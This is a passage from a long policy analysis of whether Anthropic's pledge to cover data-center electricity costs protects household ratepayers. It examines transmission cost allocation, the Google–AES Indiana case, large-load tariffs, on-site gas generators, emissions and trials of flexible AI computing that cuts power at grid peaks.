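On a natural reading, Anthropic has promised to pay for its dedicated connection and for every network upgrade listed in the utility's study. Its promise to cover cost shares "that would otherwise be passed onto consumers" would add nothing if it meant only the equipment the utility would have billed the company for anyway.

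Regional lines are harder to classify as "needed to interconnect." The phrase suggests a simple test of whether anyone would have built the equipment without the data center. That test works well for a substation at the site, but badly for a line that serves several cities, relieves an old bottleneck and also makes room for a data center. *Are data centers really paying their share?* (Paullin, 2026) reports a similar distinction from an expert, who said that local projects are fairly easy to trace to one data center but regional upgrades raise questions about who benefits and how to divide the cost across jurisdictions.

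Suppose that planners expected to need a $500 million regional line in 2036, and that they build it in 2030 because the hypothetical 1-gigawatt data center is coming. The data center will use a fifth of the line's capacity. Its fair share depends on the method:

| Method | Data center's share |
|---|---|
| It pays for the whole line, because nobody would have built it in 2030 otherwise | $500 million |
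| It pays the cost of building six years early, at 8% a year | About $185 million |
| It pays for the capacity it uses | $100 million |

Anthropic could pay any of these amounts and describe it as 100% of the upgrades it needed. Utilities and commissions choose the method, usually after a long argument, and Anthropic did not commit to the one most generous to consumers. It also didn't specify whether the 100% applies to the study's estimate or to the final cost, which can be much higher.

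### Google and AES Indiana

A dispute in Indiana shows that people can still argue over costs a company has promised to pay in full. Google plans a data center in Monrovia, southwest of Indianapolis, in the territory of the utility AES Indiana. In April 2026, AES Indiana asked the state commission to approve its contract with Google, along with transmission upgrades, batteries and solar power to serve the site. According to AES Indiana's *Google pays for what Google needs*, Google will pay for all the energy it uses and "every dollar of new infrastructure", and the utility's 533,000 existing customers will pay none of the cost.

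The Citizens Action Coalition disagreed. In a June press release, *IURC Must Prioritize Public Interest in AES Indiana Data Center Proposal* (2026), the group asked the commission to make the data center pay for all of the network upgrades, keep it liable for them even if it closed early, and set rates that reflected all the capacity Google had requested. AES Indiana had marked the rates and contract length as confidential, which made its claim hard for outsiders to test.

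The commission approved the project on October 7. It found that the agreements protect existing customers and that Google should cover at least 100% of the incremental costs of serving it, according to New Project Media's *Indiana regulator clears AES Indiana's project to serve Google data center*. Cassel (2026), in *Indiana approves AES plan to power Google data center in Monrovia*, reported that the companies and regulators say Google will pay for the whole $737 million project, but a consumer group fears that ratepayers could have to pay for $74 million of transmission upgrades.

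The two sides may just be counting different costs as Google's. For example, AES Indiana is planning about 10 miles of new high-voltage line and a substation near Monrovia, and it describes the work as strengthening the wider system that homes and businesses depend on. That line may not be part of the disputed $74 million, but the description shows why it is hard to decide which costs are Google's. The case for charging all customers gets stronger the more an upgrade helps them, even if a data center is the reason for building it now.

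Each customer's share of the cost would be modest. If AES Indiana recovered $74 million over 15 years at 8%, it would need about $8.6 million a year, or $16 per customer if split equally. Households would probably pay less than that, because large businesses use more power.

AES Indiana also argues that its customers will save money overall, because Google will help pay for the existing system. The utility advertises savings of about $770 million over the life of the project, based on Google's forecast demand. At the minimum demand in the contract, Google would contribute about $300 million to fixed costs, New Project Media reports. Even the lower figure is about four times the disputed $74 million, so existing customers could pay for some of the upgrades and still be better off overall. But Anthropic has promised to pay for 100% of the upgrades, and a data center that lowered everyone's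 bills would not meet that promise if other customers had paid for some of them.

Customers benefit only if the utility's rates account for the new revenue. In June 2026 the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (IURC) approved a $71 million rate increase for AES Indiana. The Citizens Action Coalition argued that the utility had played down the chance of a large data center arriving, and in September the commission agreed to reopen the case (Indiana Public Media, *IURC agrees to reconsider AES Indiana rate case following Google, BlackRock developments*, 2026). The state's official consumer advocate had also asked for a rehearing. In its rehearing order, the IURC (2026) treated the Google agreements as relevant to how AES Indiana divides its costs and sets its rates. The rehearing could change how much households benefit from Google's payments, though it doesn't establish that they are already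 paying for Google's equipment.

### Paying up front or by the month

A data center can pay for a grid upgrade before construction starts, or the utility can finance the work and recover the money by raising the data center's monthly charges. Anthropic has chosen the second option.

An up-front payment is safer for other customers because the utility doesn't have to borrow or add anything to its rate base, and if the data center closes, there is no balance left for them to pay. Utilities have little reason to insist on it, though, because a smaller rate base means less profit, as the Union of Concerned Scientists points out.

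Monthly charges suit Anthropic because they leave it more cash for chips and buildings. They also have one advantage for consumers, because the utility can raise Anthropic's charge if the work costs more than expected or a later study finds that another upgrade is needed. The drawback is that somebody has to lend the money until Anthropic has paid for the upgrades.

Suppose the hypothetical data center needs a $300 million upgrade. That is large but plausible, given that the Citizens Action Coalition puts the cost of connecting two Indiana data centers at more than $400 million. If the data center repays the upgrade in equal amounts over 15 years at 8% interest, its annual payment is:

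*$300 million × 0.08 ÷ (1 − 1.08⁻¹⁵) = about $35 million*

Anthropic pays $526 million over the full term, including $226 million in interest. If its own borrowing cost is above 8%, paying over time is still cheaper than paying $300 million at the start.

Higher monthly charges also protect households only if the utility subtracts that money from the costs it collects from other customers. In the PJM cases that Jacobs studied, some data centers may have contributed through special contracts, but the utilities had not subtracted any such payments from the costs they collected through transmission rates. A utility that did the same with Anthropic would collect the $35 million twice, once from the company and once from other customers, at least until a commission noticed.

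The money can also go to the wrong group of customers. Duquesne Light, a Pennsylvania utility, told regulators that it uses revenue from data centers only to lower rates for its largest class of customers. Under a rule like that, Anthropic's payments could reduce a steel mill's bill while households kept paying for the upgrade. Anthropic would therefore need an agreement with each utility to credit its payments against the cost they are meant to cover.

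### If the data center closes early

Loan payments consist mostly of interest in the early years, so the debt on the hypothetical upgrade shrinks slowly at first:

| Data center closes after | Paid so far | Balance still unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $35 million | $289 million |
| Year 5 | $175 million | $235 million |
| Year 10 | $350 million | $140 million |
| Year 12 | $421 million | $90 million |

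If the data center closes after year 5 and no other large customer takes over the site, the remaining customers could have to repay $235 million. Divided equally among as many customers as AES Indiana has, that would be about $66 per customer a year for ten years. Jacobs (2026), in *Will Electric Companies Protect Consumer Bills From Data Centers?*, reports real concern that data center owners might not stay long enough to pay the costs regulators assign to them. AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* warns of the same problem when developers pull out earlier, after a utility has begun to build for them.

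Many utilities try to prevent this with a large-load tariff, a set of special terms for very large customers. Its main protections are minimum payments, collateral and exit fees, which each cover a different kind of failure.

*Minimum payments* help when a data center stays open but uses less power than planned. Suppose the hypothetical data center drew only half of its contracted demand and the utility charged for the upgrade by the megawatt. Without a minimum, it would pay $17.5 million of the $35 million due each year. With the 85% minimum in Virginia's rules for very large customers, it would pay almost $30 million.

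*Exit fees* apply when the customer leaves. If the fee equaled the unpaid balance, the hypothetical data center would owe $235 million on leaving after year 5, and other customers would owe nothing. A bankrupt company may not be able to pay the fee, so utilities also ask for *collateral*, such as cash or a bank guarantee. With collateral worth two years of payments, the utility could recover $70 million, but $165 million would still be at risk.

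If the upgrade is paid off on a 15-year schedule, a 12-year contract would leave $90 million unpaid. More would be left unpaid if the utility recovers the cost over the life of the equipment, as utilities ordinarily do. A $300 million upgrade depreciated in equal amounts over 40 years would still have $187.5 million on the utility's books when a 15-year contract ended.

AES Indiana's contract with Google uses all of these protections. It lasts at least 15 years and requires a minimum level of demand. Google must provide financial guarantees upfront, and exit provisions are supposed to make it cover any leftover costs if it leaves. AES Indiana has not published the amounts, so outsiders can't run the same calculation for Monrovia. Indiana law also requires a utility that seeks approval for such a project to file an agreement describing the customer's financial assurances (Counsel Stack's *Indiana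 § 8-1-7.9-23*). If the customer later stops needing service, the commission can investigate and modify or revoke its approval (Counsel Stack's *Indiana § 8-1-7.9-24*). The Citizens Action Coalition notes that utilities don't have to use this law to serve data centers.

The tariff closest to Anthropic's operations belongs to Indiana Michigan Power, which serves New Carlisle. It covers new or expanded sites of at least 70 megawatts, and companies whose sites total at least 150 megawatts, as Utility Dive reported. The utility expected its peak demand in Indiana to rise from 2,800 megawatts to more than 7,000 by 2030, so one failed project could leave a lot of equipment idle. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the Citizens Action Coalition signed the settlement behind the tariff, and the state commission approved it in February 2025, according to Indiana Michigan Power (2025). The commission changed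 only the terms for customers that cut their contracted capacity by more than 20% (Power Technology), which matters because a customer that can reduce its contracted capacity can also reduce its minimum payment.

### Do large customers already pay?

Utilities and technology companies often object that large customers already pay for their own grid connections, so a pledge to do so changes little. The objection has some merit. Google has a contract to pay for its connections in Indiana, and Indiana Michigan Power said its tariff would keep the cost of grid upgrades off existing customers' bills. Vaughan's *Why Amazon and Microsoft Are Taking Communities' Side Against Utilities* describes data center developers opposing utility proposals that would have made the public pay some of the costs.

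A data center can also lower other customers' bills without paying separately for its upgrades. Suppose a utility zone has 10 gigawatts of peak demand and transmission costs of $1 billion a year, or $100 million per gigawatt. The hypothetical data center adds 1 gigawatt of demand and $35 million a year in upgrade costs. If the utility spreads the $1,035 million total over 11 gigawatts, each gigawatt costs about $94 million. Existing customers then pay about $59 million a year less, even though they cover most of the upgrade.

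On the same repayment terms, however, the existing customers in the example would lose money if the upgrade cost more than about $856 million. They would also lose money if the data center never reached its planned demand, because the same cost would be spread over less usage. The saving also assumes that the data center pays the ordinary rate for the existing network, but large customers sometimes negotiate a lower one. Citizens Action Coalition calculated in *Citizen Power* (2026) that Amazon's deal with NIPSCO, a utility in northern Indiana, would bring in about $2 billion less over the contract than the transmission rates that steel mills pay.

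In the PJM records, utilities described only six of 130 connections as paid for by the customer, which also casts doubt on the claim that large customers already pay. Large-load tariffs don't resolve that doubt, because most of their terms ensure that a data center keeps paying its bill but don't determine which costs the bill includes. The Union of Concerned Scientists criticizes utilities in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio for seeking commitments of 10 to 15 years from data centers without taking steps to keep connection costs out of everyone's rates.

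Indiana Michigan Power's tariff has the same gap. The Citizens Action Coalition's program director praised the settlement as a "landmark" when it was reached, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indiana ratepayer advocates hail ‘landmark’ settlement with data centers, utility company*. But the settlement left cost allocation to later proceedings. By July 2026 the coalition was accusing the utility of shifting more than $400 million onto its customers to connect Amazon's New Carlisle campus and a Google data center in Fort Wayne. That figure is the advocacy group's reading of a rate proceeding, and it combines the two sites. Anthropic may owe part of it if its commitment covers New Carlisle.

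## Matching demand with new power plants

A data center that pays for its own substation and lines can still raise other people's bills. If nobody builds a power plant to supply it, it competes with other customers for the output of existing plants. In its February announcement, *Covering electricity price increases*, Anthropic said it would work to bring net-new generation online "to match our data centers' electricity needs". It didn't define "match", and how well consumers are protected depends heavily on the definition.

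### What counts as a match

New supply protects other customers if it would not otherwise have been built, starts when the data center starts, serves the same part of the grid, and can run when demand peaks. A power purchase can meet only some of these conditions.

The hardest thing to prove is that a plant is net-new, because that depends on what would have happened without the buyer. A nuclear plant that has run for 40 years usually doesn't count as net-new, since the data center takes power that other customers were using. It could count if it would otherwise have closed. A planned solar farm may count, but the developer might have found another customer. The best evidence is a long contract that the buyer signed before the lenders committed their money.

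Timing is a problem because data centers can be built faster than power plants. Epoch AI estimates that at Lake Mariner in New York, less than a year passed between the first land clearing and the start of the first building. If a new plant opened two years after the hypothetical 1-gigawatt data center, existing plants would have to supply about 14 terawatt-hours in the meantime. Anthropic has promised to estimate and cover the price effect during such a gap. In PJM, the new plant can help hold down the capacity price for the year the data center opens only if it competes in that year's capacity auction, which is held about three years earlier.

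A new power plant's location matters because transmission lines limit where its electricity can go. The main Texas grid has only weak links to its neighbors, so a wind farm there would do almost nothing to lower electricity prices in Ohio. Even inside PJM, a crowded transmission line can keep a distant plant's power from reaching the area where a data center has raised demand.

Companies that claim to run on clean power face similar questions. Heatmap, a climate news site, describes a fight over how to judge their power purchases, with Google and Microsoft on one side and Meta and Amazon on the other. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a nonprofit that writes voluntary standards for reporting emissions, will decide which method companies use. Some reformers want to give companies credit only for clean power generated in the same hour they use it and close enough to be delivered to them. Meeting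 this standard in every hour would also protect consumers when demand peaks, which matching only the yearly total might not do.

### Solar power for the hypothetical data center

Suppose Anthropic paid for enough new solar farms in PJM to produce the 7 terawatt-hours that the hypothetical data center uses in a year. Because of night, clouds and short winter days, assume that the farms produce 25% of their theoretical maximum. They would need a capacity of:

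*7,008 gigawatt-hours ÷ (8,760 hours × 0.25) = 3.2 gigawatts*

Around noon on a clear day, the farms could produce four times the data center's average draw of 0.8 gigawatts, and the surplus would push down energy prices for everyone. After sunset they would produce nothing, and the data center would take all its power from other plants.

The grid is most likely to run short on hot evenings, when solar output is fading, and on winter mornings before sunrise. Grid operators therefore count only a small part of a solar farm's capacity toward meeting peak demand. The table uses 10% as an illustration. It also counts a four-hour battery at half its power, because a shortage can last longer than four hours, and assumes that a gas plant keeps a quarter of its generators in reserve.

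| New supply | Energy in a year | Contribution at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 GW of solar | 7 TWh | 0.32 GW |
| 3.2 GW of solar and a 1 GW, four-hour battery | Slightly under 7 TWh | 0.82 GW |
| 10 GW of solar | 22 TWh | 1 GW |
| 1.33 GW of gas generators | 7 TWh | 1 GW |

With solar alone, Anthropic could report that it had matched all of the data center's yearly electricity use while 0.68 gigawatts of its peak demand had no new supply behind it. In PJM's July 2026 auction, where the price was already at the cap, that gap would have widened the region's shortfall from 6.8 gigawatts to about 7.5. In an auction where the price stayed below the cap, other buyers would pay for the gap. At the earlier illustration's rate of up to $250 million per gigawatt per year, it would cost them up to $170 million a year.

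Batteries close much of the gap on an ordinary summer evening. Four gigawatt-hours of storage would run the data center at full power for four hours. Two days of heavy cloud in January are much harder to cover, because the data center would use about 38 gigawatt-hours. Anthropic could, for example, get most of the year's energy from solar and use gas or nuclear on the worst days, but the February wording doesn't require it to cover those days.

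### What Anthropic has bought and signed

Anthropic's largest known purchase of power equipment is 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators for $3.4 billion. The Financial Times first reported the deal in November 2026, and Stan (2026) gives the main terms in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*. OnePWR Solutions, a power supplier in San Antonio, had ordered the generators from Caterpillar about two years earlier but needed money to complete the purchase. Anthropic first planned to buy power from OnePWR, but in late September it took over the orders and the work needed to install the machines. They should become available within two years, according to Hong (2026) in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*. Nobody has disclosed where the generators will run.

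Both companies declined to comment to the Financial Times. Piper Sandler, OnePWR's financial adviser, provides partial confirmation by listing a $3.4 billion sale of OnePWR's power-generation platform to an unnamed AI lab. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026) adds that the adviser's notice gives no capacity and that Anthropic's stock-offering filing doesn't link its gas arrangements to OnePWR.

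Those arrangements cover planned data centers with their own gas plants. According to Global Data Center Hub, some run for 20 years with payments that rise each year. They have take-or-pay terms, so Anthropic pays for contracted computing capacity even if it does not use it, and they pass fuel costs on to Anthropic without a cap.

The uncapped fuel terms could become expensive. Gas in the United States is priced per million British thermal units (MMBtu). If the hypothetical data center ran on simple turbines or engines that burned about 9,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, it would use 63 million MMBtu a year. Each $1 rise in the price per MMBtu would then cost Anthropic $63 million a year.

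These terms also help to show that the plants are net-new. Global Data Center Hub argues that a gas plant needs a buyer who will pay for decades whatever happens to fuel prices, and that developers can finance these plants only because of Anthropic's terms. If that's right, the plants would not exist without Anthropic. Anthropic's guarantee of up to $500 million for a data center provider's power contract is weaker evidence, because the provider may be buying from plants that were already running.

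Anthropic has made no direct commitment to renewable power in the United States, according to the Better Data Center Project, which reviewed its deals in November 2026 and found commitments only in Norway and Canada. As of early December, Anthropic also appears to have no public US nuclear or battery contract in its own name. *Frontier Climate adds Anthropic to buyers group, makes new financing pledge* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company joined Frontier, a group of buyers that pays to remove carbon dioxide from the air. This may offset some emissions, but it doesn't add to the electricity supply.

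### Does on-site gas protect households?

A data center that runs entirely on its own generators serves the pledge's aim well. It doesn't need a new transmission line, buys no electricity in the wholesale market, and adds nothing to the capacity that PJM has to secure. Its generators can run on a winter morning as easily as at noon, and because they are next to the data center, congested transmission lines can't keep their power from reaching it.

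This holds only while the data center stays off the grid, and on-site plants have had problems this year. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout*, an October 2026 newsletter, describes cracked turbines at the Colossus campus in Memphis and a power failure at a Vantage data center in Virginia that left it running on diesel for nearly 24 hours. These problems arise partly because AI computing can change its power draw by megawatts within milliseconds, which strains the machines. Many developers also lack experience in running power plants.

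A data center with on-site gas generation can keep a grid connection as a backup. The utility then needs enough lines and power plants on standby to meet a sudden gigawatt of demand, possibly on the coldest morning of the year. Households avoid the cost of that standby capacity only if Anthropic pays for it or agrees to go without backup when the grid is short of power.

#### Competition for generators

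The OnePWR deal also shows how hard it is to decide whether supply is net-new. Without Anthropic's money, OnePWR might have lost its place in the queue, but many other buyers are waiting behind it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal* explains that Anthropic avoided placing a new large order and waiting for Caterpillar to fit it into its production schedule. If factories are already making all the generators they can, Anthropic's purchase changes who gets 1.7 gigawatts of equipment over the next two years without increasing the total.

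The effect on households depends mainly on who would have bought the generators otherwise. Another data center would probably have used them in the same way, but a utility could have used them to supply the grid. Their 1.7 gigawatts is more than three times the 525 megawatts that PJM's July 2026 auction secured from new plants and upgrades.

The loss to the grid is probably smaller than that comparison suggests. Caterpillar's machines are much smaller than the turbines in a typical utility plant, so utilities may not have been trying to buy them. Anthropic competes more directly with utilities for transformers and other electrical equipment, which every kind of power plant needs and which Anthropic warned in its filing can take years to obtain. Over time, high prices and full order books should also lead manufacturers to expand, and orders like Anthropic's would then increase the total supply.

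#### Competition for fuel

A data center that burns natural gas leaves less for other power plants and home furnaces. Anthropic acknowledged this in its filing, which Hong quotes: "we expect increased competition among users for the same natural gas supply". The company was warning investors about its own costs, but utilities and, through them, their customers also use that gas.

One site would have little effect on national gas demand. The hypothetical data center would burn about 61 billion cubic feet a year, or roughly 0.2% of the 33 trillion that the United States uses. But Latitude Media cites an estimate by the research firm Cleanview that developers have 110 gigawatts of on-site gas projects underway, up from 20 gigawatts in the summer of 2025. If they built all of it, kept a quarter in reserve and ran the rest like the hypothetical plant, they would burn about 5 trillion cubic feet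 a year, or 15% of current US consumption.

Many planned projects will never run. Sheldon Kimber, who heads the power developer Intersect, told Latitude Media that inexperienced teams have filled the pipeline of projects "largely with trash".

The type of generator also matters. The Better Data Center Project estimates that on-site gas will supply about 2.5 gigawatts of Anthropic's contracted power and that 80% of this capacity will be simple turbines and engines. A modern combined-cycle plant, which uses the turbine's waste heat to generate more electricity, needs about 6,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour. A simple plant that burns 9,000 uses nearly 40% more gas for the same output. If an efficient gas plant would otherwise have powered the hypothetical data center, Anthropic could increase total demand for gas by moving the data center off the grid.

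A higher gas price would raise households' heating bills and also their electricity bills, since gas plants often set the wholesale price of electricity. For illustration, if the price rose by 1 cent per MMBtu on all the gas the country uses, buyers would pay about $340 million more a year. A home that used 60 MMBtu of gas for heating and 10,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year would pay about $1.30 more, assuming that gas plants set its electricity price all year.

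No one seems to have published an estimate of how much Anthropic's gas purchases would add to household bills, and EconoTimes notes that the filing gives none for the OnePWR deal. Latitude Media reports that competition from data centers should drive gas prices up further, but it also mentions strong demand for US gas exports because of the war with Iran and the disruption in the Strait of Hormuz. Anthropic's share of any increase would be difficult to separate from these other causes. The effect could be much larger near a particular site than nationally, because a full pipeline can raise the local price even when gas is plentiful elsewhere.

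The pledge may not cover higher bills that result if an on-site gas plant raises the price of gas. Anthropic promised to cover increases in electricity prices, which excludes higher heating bills. It is less clear whether the pledge covers higher electricity bills caused by more expensive gas. But an on-site gas plant is new generation, so on a literal reading, Anthropic owes nothing for the plant's effect on fuel prices once it is running.

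### The fuel mix in 2028

On-site gas would supply only about a quarter of the capacity that the Better Data Center Project could link to particular sites, and the grid would supply the rest. Counting both sources, the group estimates that gas will provide 87% and coal 11% of the electricity for Anthropic's contracted US data centers in 2028.

The group based these figures on the plants that would produce more because of Anthropic's data centers, not on the average mix on the local grid, which usually includes nuclear, wind and solar power. Wind and solar farms already generate whatever the weather allows, and nuclear plants usually run at full power, so they can't produce much more when a new customer arrives, but gas and coal plants can. The group therefore assumed that, without commitments to new renewable capacity, fossil plants would meet the new demand, and it credited Anthropic with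 no renewable power from the grid.

That assumption is reasonable for 2028, because two years is too short for the set of power plants to change much. It's less safe for later years, when developers will have had time to respond to higher demand. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) models additions to the grid through 2035 under several scenarios. In some of them, higher demand from data centers more than doubles the amount of new solar. Where conditions favor fossil fuels, most of the new capacity is gas, and more data centers increase gas's share.

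If existing gas and coal plants generate more power to serve Anthropic, other customers also pay more for electricity. The 2028 estimate therefore implies that Anthropic's commitment to cover price increases will apply to much of its capacity, unless it arranges more new supply before then.

The Better Data Center Project used the fuel mix to estimate that the data centers would emit 17 to 38 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2028. Its middle estimate, 32 million, is close to the 31.1 million that California's power plants emitted in 2024. The range reflects uncertainty about how hard the data centers will run and how much cooling they will need. At the group's estimate of emissions per megawatt-hour, 32 million tons corresponds to about 67 terawatt-hours of electricity, more than nine times the hypothetical data center's use. The data centers would add 1.1% to 2.5% to the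 US power sector's emissions.

WattTime, a nonprofit that studies the emissions from electricity use, made a similar calculation for the whole industry. If gas supplied all the growth in US data center demand that the Berkeley laboratory projected through 2028, emissions would rise by about 180 million tons a year. WattTime stresses that the real figure depends on where companies build and how they power the sites.

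### The climate criticism and Anthropic's position

Climate groups have objected to the gas purchases mainly because of emissions and air pollution. Climate Power's *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026), a press release from a US advocacy group, came out the day after the generator deal became public. According to the group's tracker, Anthropic's data centers now have a larger air pollution footprint than those of Musk's xAI and SpaceX, although Anthropic was one of the cleaner companies when tracking began. Lori Lodes, the group's president, urged the company to spend its billions on clean power and protections for the communities where it operates.

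Journalists made related points around the time of Anthropic's stock offering. Yoder (2026), in *Even the 'good guys' of AI are locking in fossil fuels*, asked why a company that presents itself as developing AI safely leaves out its own effect on the climate. Worland (2026), in *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO*, observed that Anthropic was relying on gas while saying little about the climate implications. *OpenAI, Anthropic Face Climate Questions Ahead of Potential IPOs* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, noted that even ExxonMobil has voluntarily published sustainability reports for years.

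Anthropic explains that it needs power quickly. It says it is working to add geothermal, wind, solar and newer technologies to its energy mix. But in a passage of the filing quoted by Latitude Media, it warned that clean energy might cost more, or that suppliers might not be able to provide enough of it in time. Rhodium Group's *Assessing Data Center Power Options with the Transition Acceleration Framework* (2026) provides independent support for this, describing long queues for grid connections and clean sources of round-the-clock power that are still at an early stage and expensive. Each month of delay also postpones the return on a data center's chips, which are worth far more than its power supply. But the same analysis notes that gas turbines are on back order too, so gas is a quick option mainly for a company that can buy someone else's place in line.

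In *Policy*, a statement of its positions, Anthropic calls for faster permits for geothermal, gas and nuclear projects and for long-distance power lines. It also argues that the rest of the industry should make commitments like its own, and mentions a similar one it has made in Australia. Faster permits could help consumers by shortening the time between a data center's opening and the arrival of new supply. They would also make more gas plants possible, which the climate groups oppose.

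Besides lowering emissions, a new solar farm or nuclear plant would serve the pledge because it burns no gas, which would ease the competition for fuel that on-site generators add to. If Anthropic chose solar, though, it would also have to pay for batteries or another source of power for the evening and winter peaks. Otherwise, households would save on fuel but pay more for capacity.

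## Cutting power use when demand peaks

A data center that uses less power during the hours when the grid runs short needs less new supply. Anthropic is investing in curtailment systems that would make these cuts. They would reduce the data center's annual electricity use only slightly, but other customers can save a lot of money because those few hours determine how many power plants and lines a region needs.

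### Why a few hours matter

Utilities and grid operators build for the highest demand they expect, which may last only a few hours on the hottest or coldest days, so much of the equipment sits idle the rest of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study of 22 US grid regions, found that average demand was 53% of the peak. Tom Wilson, who has worked on energy issues for more than four decades, told Canary Media that a data center's effect on the grid depends on when it needs power as well as how much.

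If the hypothetical 1-gigawatt data center agrees to use 25% less at PJM's peak, PJM can plan for 750 megawatts instead of 1,000. The region's requirement falls by 250 megawatts, or slightly more with the reserve margin. At the latest auction price, the data center's own capacity charge falls by:

*250 MW × $325 × 365 days = about $30 million a year*

Other buyers would save up to $62.5 million a year at the earlier example's rate of $250 million per gigawatt. Even making the cut for 100 hours a year would reduce the data center's annual electricity use by only 25 gigawatt-hours, or less than 0.4%.

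How much the cut saves other buyers depends on market conditions. PJM's July 2026 auction hit its price cap, and the cut would only have reduced the region's shortfall from about 7.8 gigawatts to 7.6. That would have lowered the risk of blackouts but not what other buyers paid.

Cutting power use at peak times can also save money on the grid itself. If a line or transformer would overload only at the peak, and a data center cuts back during those hours, the utility may be able to connect the data center before replacing the equipment, or without replacing it.

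### Ways to make the cut

A data center operator can draw less power from the grid by computing less, moving work to another site, or switching to another power source. Training is easier to scale back than serving users because nobody is waiting for an immediate answer. The operator can lower the power limit on each chip, which slows the work, or save the job's progress and pause it. User requests are harder to slow down, but another data center can handle them if it has the model loaded and enough spare chips.

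Batteries and backup generators work for both, since the chips don't have to slow down. For the hypothetical data center, a battery to replace 250 megawatts for four hours would cost $250 million at an assumed $250 per kilowatt-hour. Spread over 15 years at 8%, that is about $29 million a year, almost exactly the capacity charge it could save. But a grid operator that counted a four-hour battery at half its power would credit only 125 megawatts, cutting the saving to about $15 million a year.

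| Method | Main cost | Training | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the chips' power | Slower work | Suitable | Only if users accept slower answers |
| Pause jobs | Delay | Suitable, if the job saves its progress first | Suitable only for work that can wait |
| Move work to another region | Spare chips there, slightly slower answers | Difficult for a very large job | Suitable |
| Batteries | About $29 million a year in the example | Suitable | Suitable |
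| Diesel generators | About $280 of fuel per megawatt-hour at $4 a gallon, plus exhaust | Suitable | Suitable |

Most data centers already have diesel generators for emergencies, so the extra cost of running them when demand peaks is mainly fuel. Air-quality rules often limit how long the generators can run.

Data centers can disrupt the grid if they switch to their own generators without coordination. On July 22, 2026, data centers drawing nearly 3.9 gigawatts unexpectedly did so after a routine disturbance on the transmission network. PJM (2026) called it the largest such transfer in its history and reported effects on voltage and frequency. A sudden drop in demand leaves power plants producing too much electricity, so a useful cut has to follow the grid operator's instructions.

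### Trials of flexible computing

Most of the detailed evidence comes from Emerald AI, a company that sells software for adjusting data centers' power use. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports the company's May 2025 test of the software on 256 Nvidia chips at an Oracle data center in Phoenix. Two local utilities required the software to cut power by 25% during the evening peak, hold the cut for three hours, and take 15 minutes to ramp down and up. It did so on both test days.

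The researchers had sorted the jobs into four groups by how much slowdown users would accept over several hours: none, 10%, 25% or 50%. Across 33 experiments with 212 jobs, no job exceeded its limit. This result is less impressive for the most flexible jobs, which could lose half their speed and still pass. The software slowed or paused training, fine-tuning and batches of non-urgent requests but left real-time serving alone.

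*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial in London that tested faster and longer cuts. The trial ran 96 newer Nvidia chips for five days while the utility National Grid and EPRI sent 22 requests, some without warning. In a replay of a 2019 power failure, the cluster cut its use by about 30% in 40 seconds. In other tests it held cuts of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours. The software slowed lower-priority jobs so that high-priority jobs could run at almost full speed.

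The same paper tested moving user requests from Ashburn, Virginia, to Chicago. The researchers limited the power of 80 chips in Ashburn for three hours, and a load balancer sent some of the work to an identical cluster in Chicago. Users in Ashburn would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for an answer to begin, which few people would notice. The requests came from a benchmarking tool, not real customers. Both cities are in PJM's region, so moving work between them can relieve a crowded power line in Virginia, but most of the demand stays in PJM's total.

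These clusters were tiny. The London one drew 130 kilowatts, and the hypothetical data center is more than 7,000 times larger. A bigger test may come soon. In a September article, *Data centers can be good citizens*, Emerald AI's chief executive, Sivaram (2026), wrote that a flexible site of nearly 100 megawatts would start up in Virginia later in the year.

A data center's mix of jobs may affect its ability to cut power more than its size does. In the trials, the software protected urgent jobs by slowing less urgent ones. Anthropic expects to use a 5-gigawatt data center for a single training run, which would leave no other jobs to slow. The operator could still limit every chip's power, but the whole run would take longer.

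### How much demand the grid could absorb

In the Duke study, Norris and colleagues estimated how much new demand the country could serve without more power plants if the new customers accepted brief cuts. They used hourly demand data from 2016 to 2024 for regions that cover 95% of the US summer peak. They added a constant new load to each region and assumed it would be reduced whenever total demand would otherwise exceed the highest past peak for that season. Then they calculated how large the new load could be if these cuts removed only a small share of its yearly energy use.

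| Energy given up | New load, US | New load, PJM | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 13.3 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 17.8 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 23.6 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

Even the lowest US figure is well above the 50 gigawatts that Anthropic expects AI to need. But the cuts would sometimes have to be deeper than the 25% in the Phoenix trial. In the 0.25% case, the new load would have to fall by more than a quarter in about 35 of the 85 hours, and by more than half in about 12. Colangelo and colleagues cite research suggesting that cuts of roughly 25% for up to 200 hours a year could make room for 100 gigawatts. The Duke results don't support that unless data centers add batteries or generators for the hours that need deeper cuts.

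The study also left out transmission limits, which could prevent a region with enough power plants from delivering their output to a new data center. Norris and colleagues say their results do not accurately estimate how much load the system can add. They add that they may have underestimated this amount in one respect, because utilities keep reserves above the highest past peak.

The study also assumed that a region could serve its full summer peak in April or October, but plant owners often schedule maintenance for those months. PJM (2026) told a FERC conference in October that data centers' nearly constant use makes it harder to keep the grid reliable in spring and fall. PJM's demand has grown since 2024 and its latest auction fell short, so data centers that expect full power at all times may already have taken some of the 13.3 gigawatts, leaving less for others.

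### Cuts that a grid operator can count on

If PJM doesn't know in advance that the hypothetical data center will cut its power use, PJM buys capacity for the full gigawatt and consumers pay for it, even if the data center cuts back on every hot afternoon.

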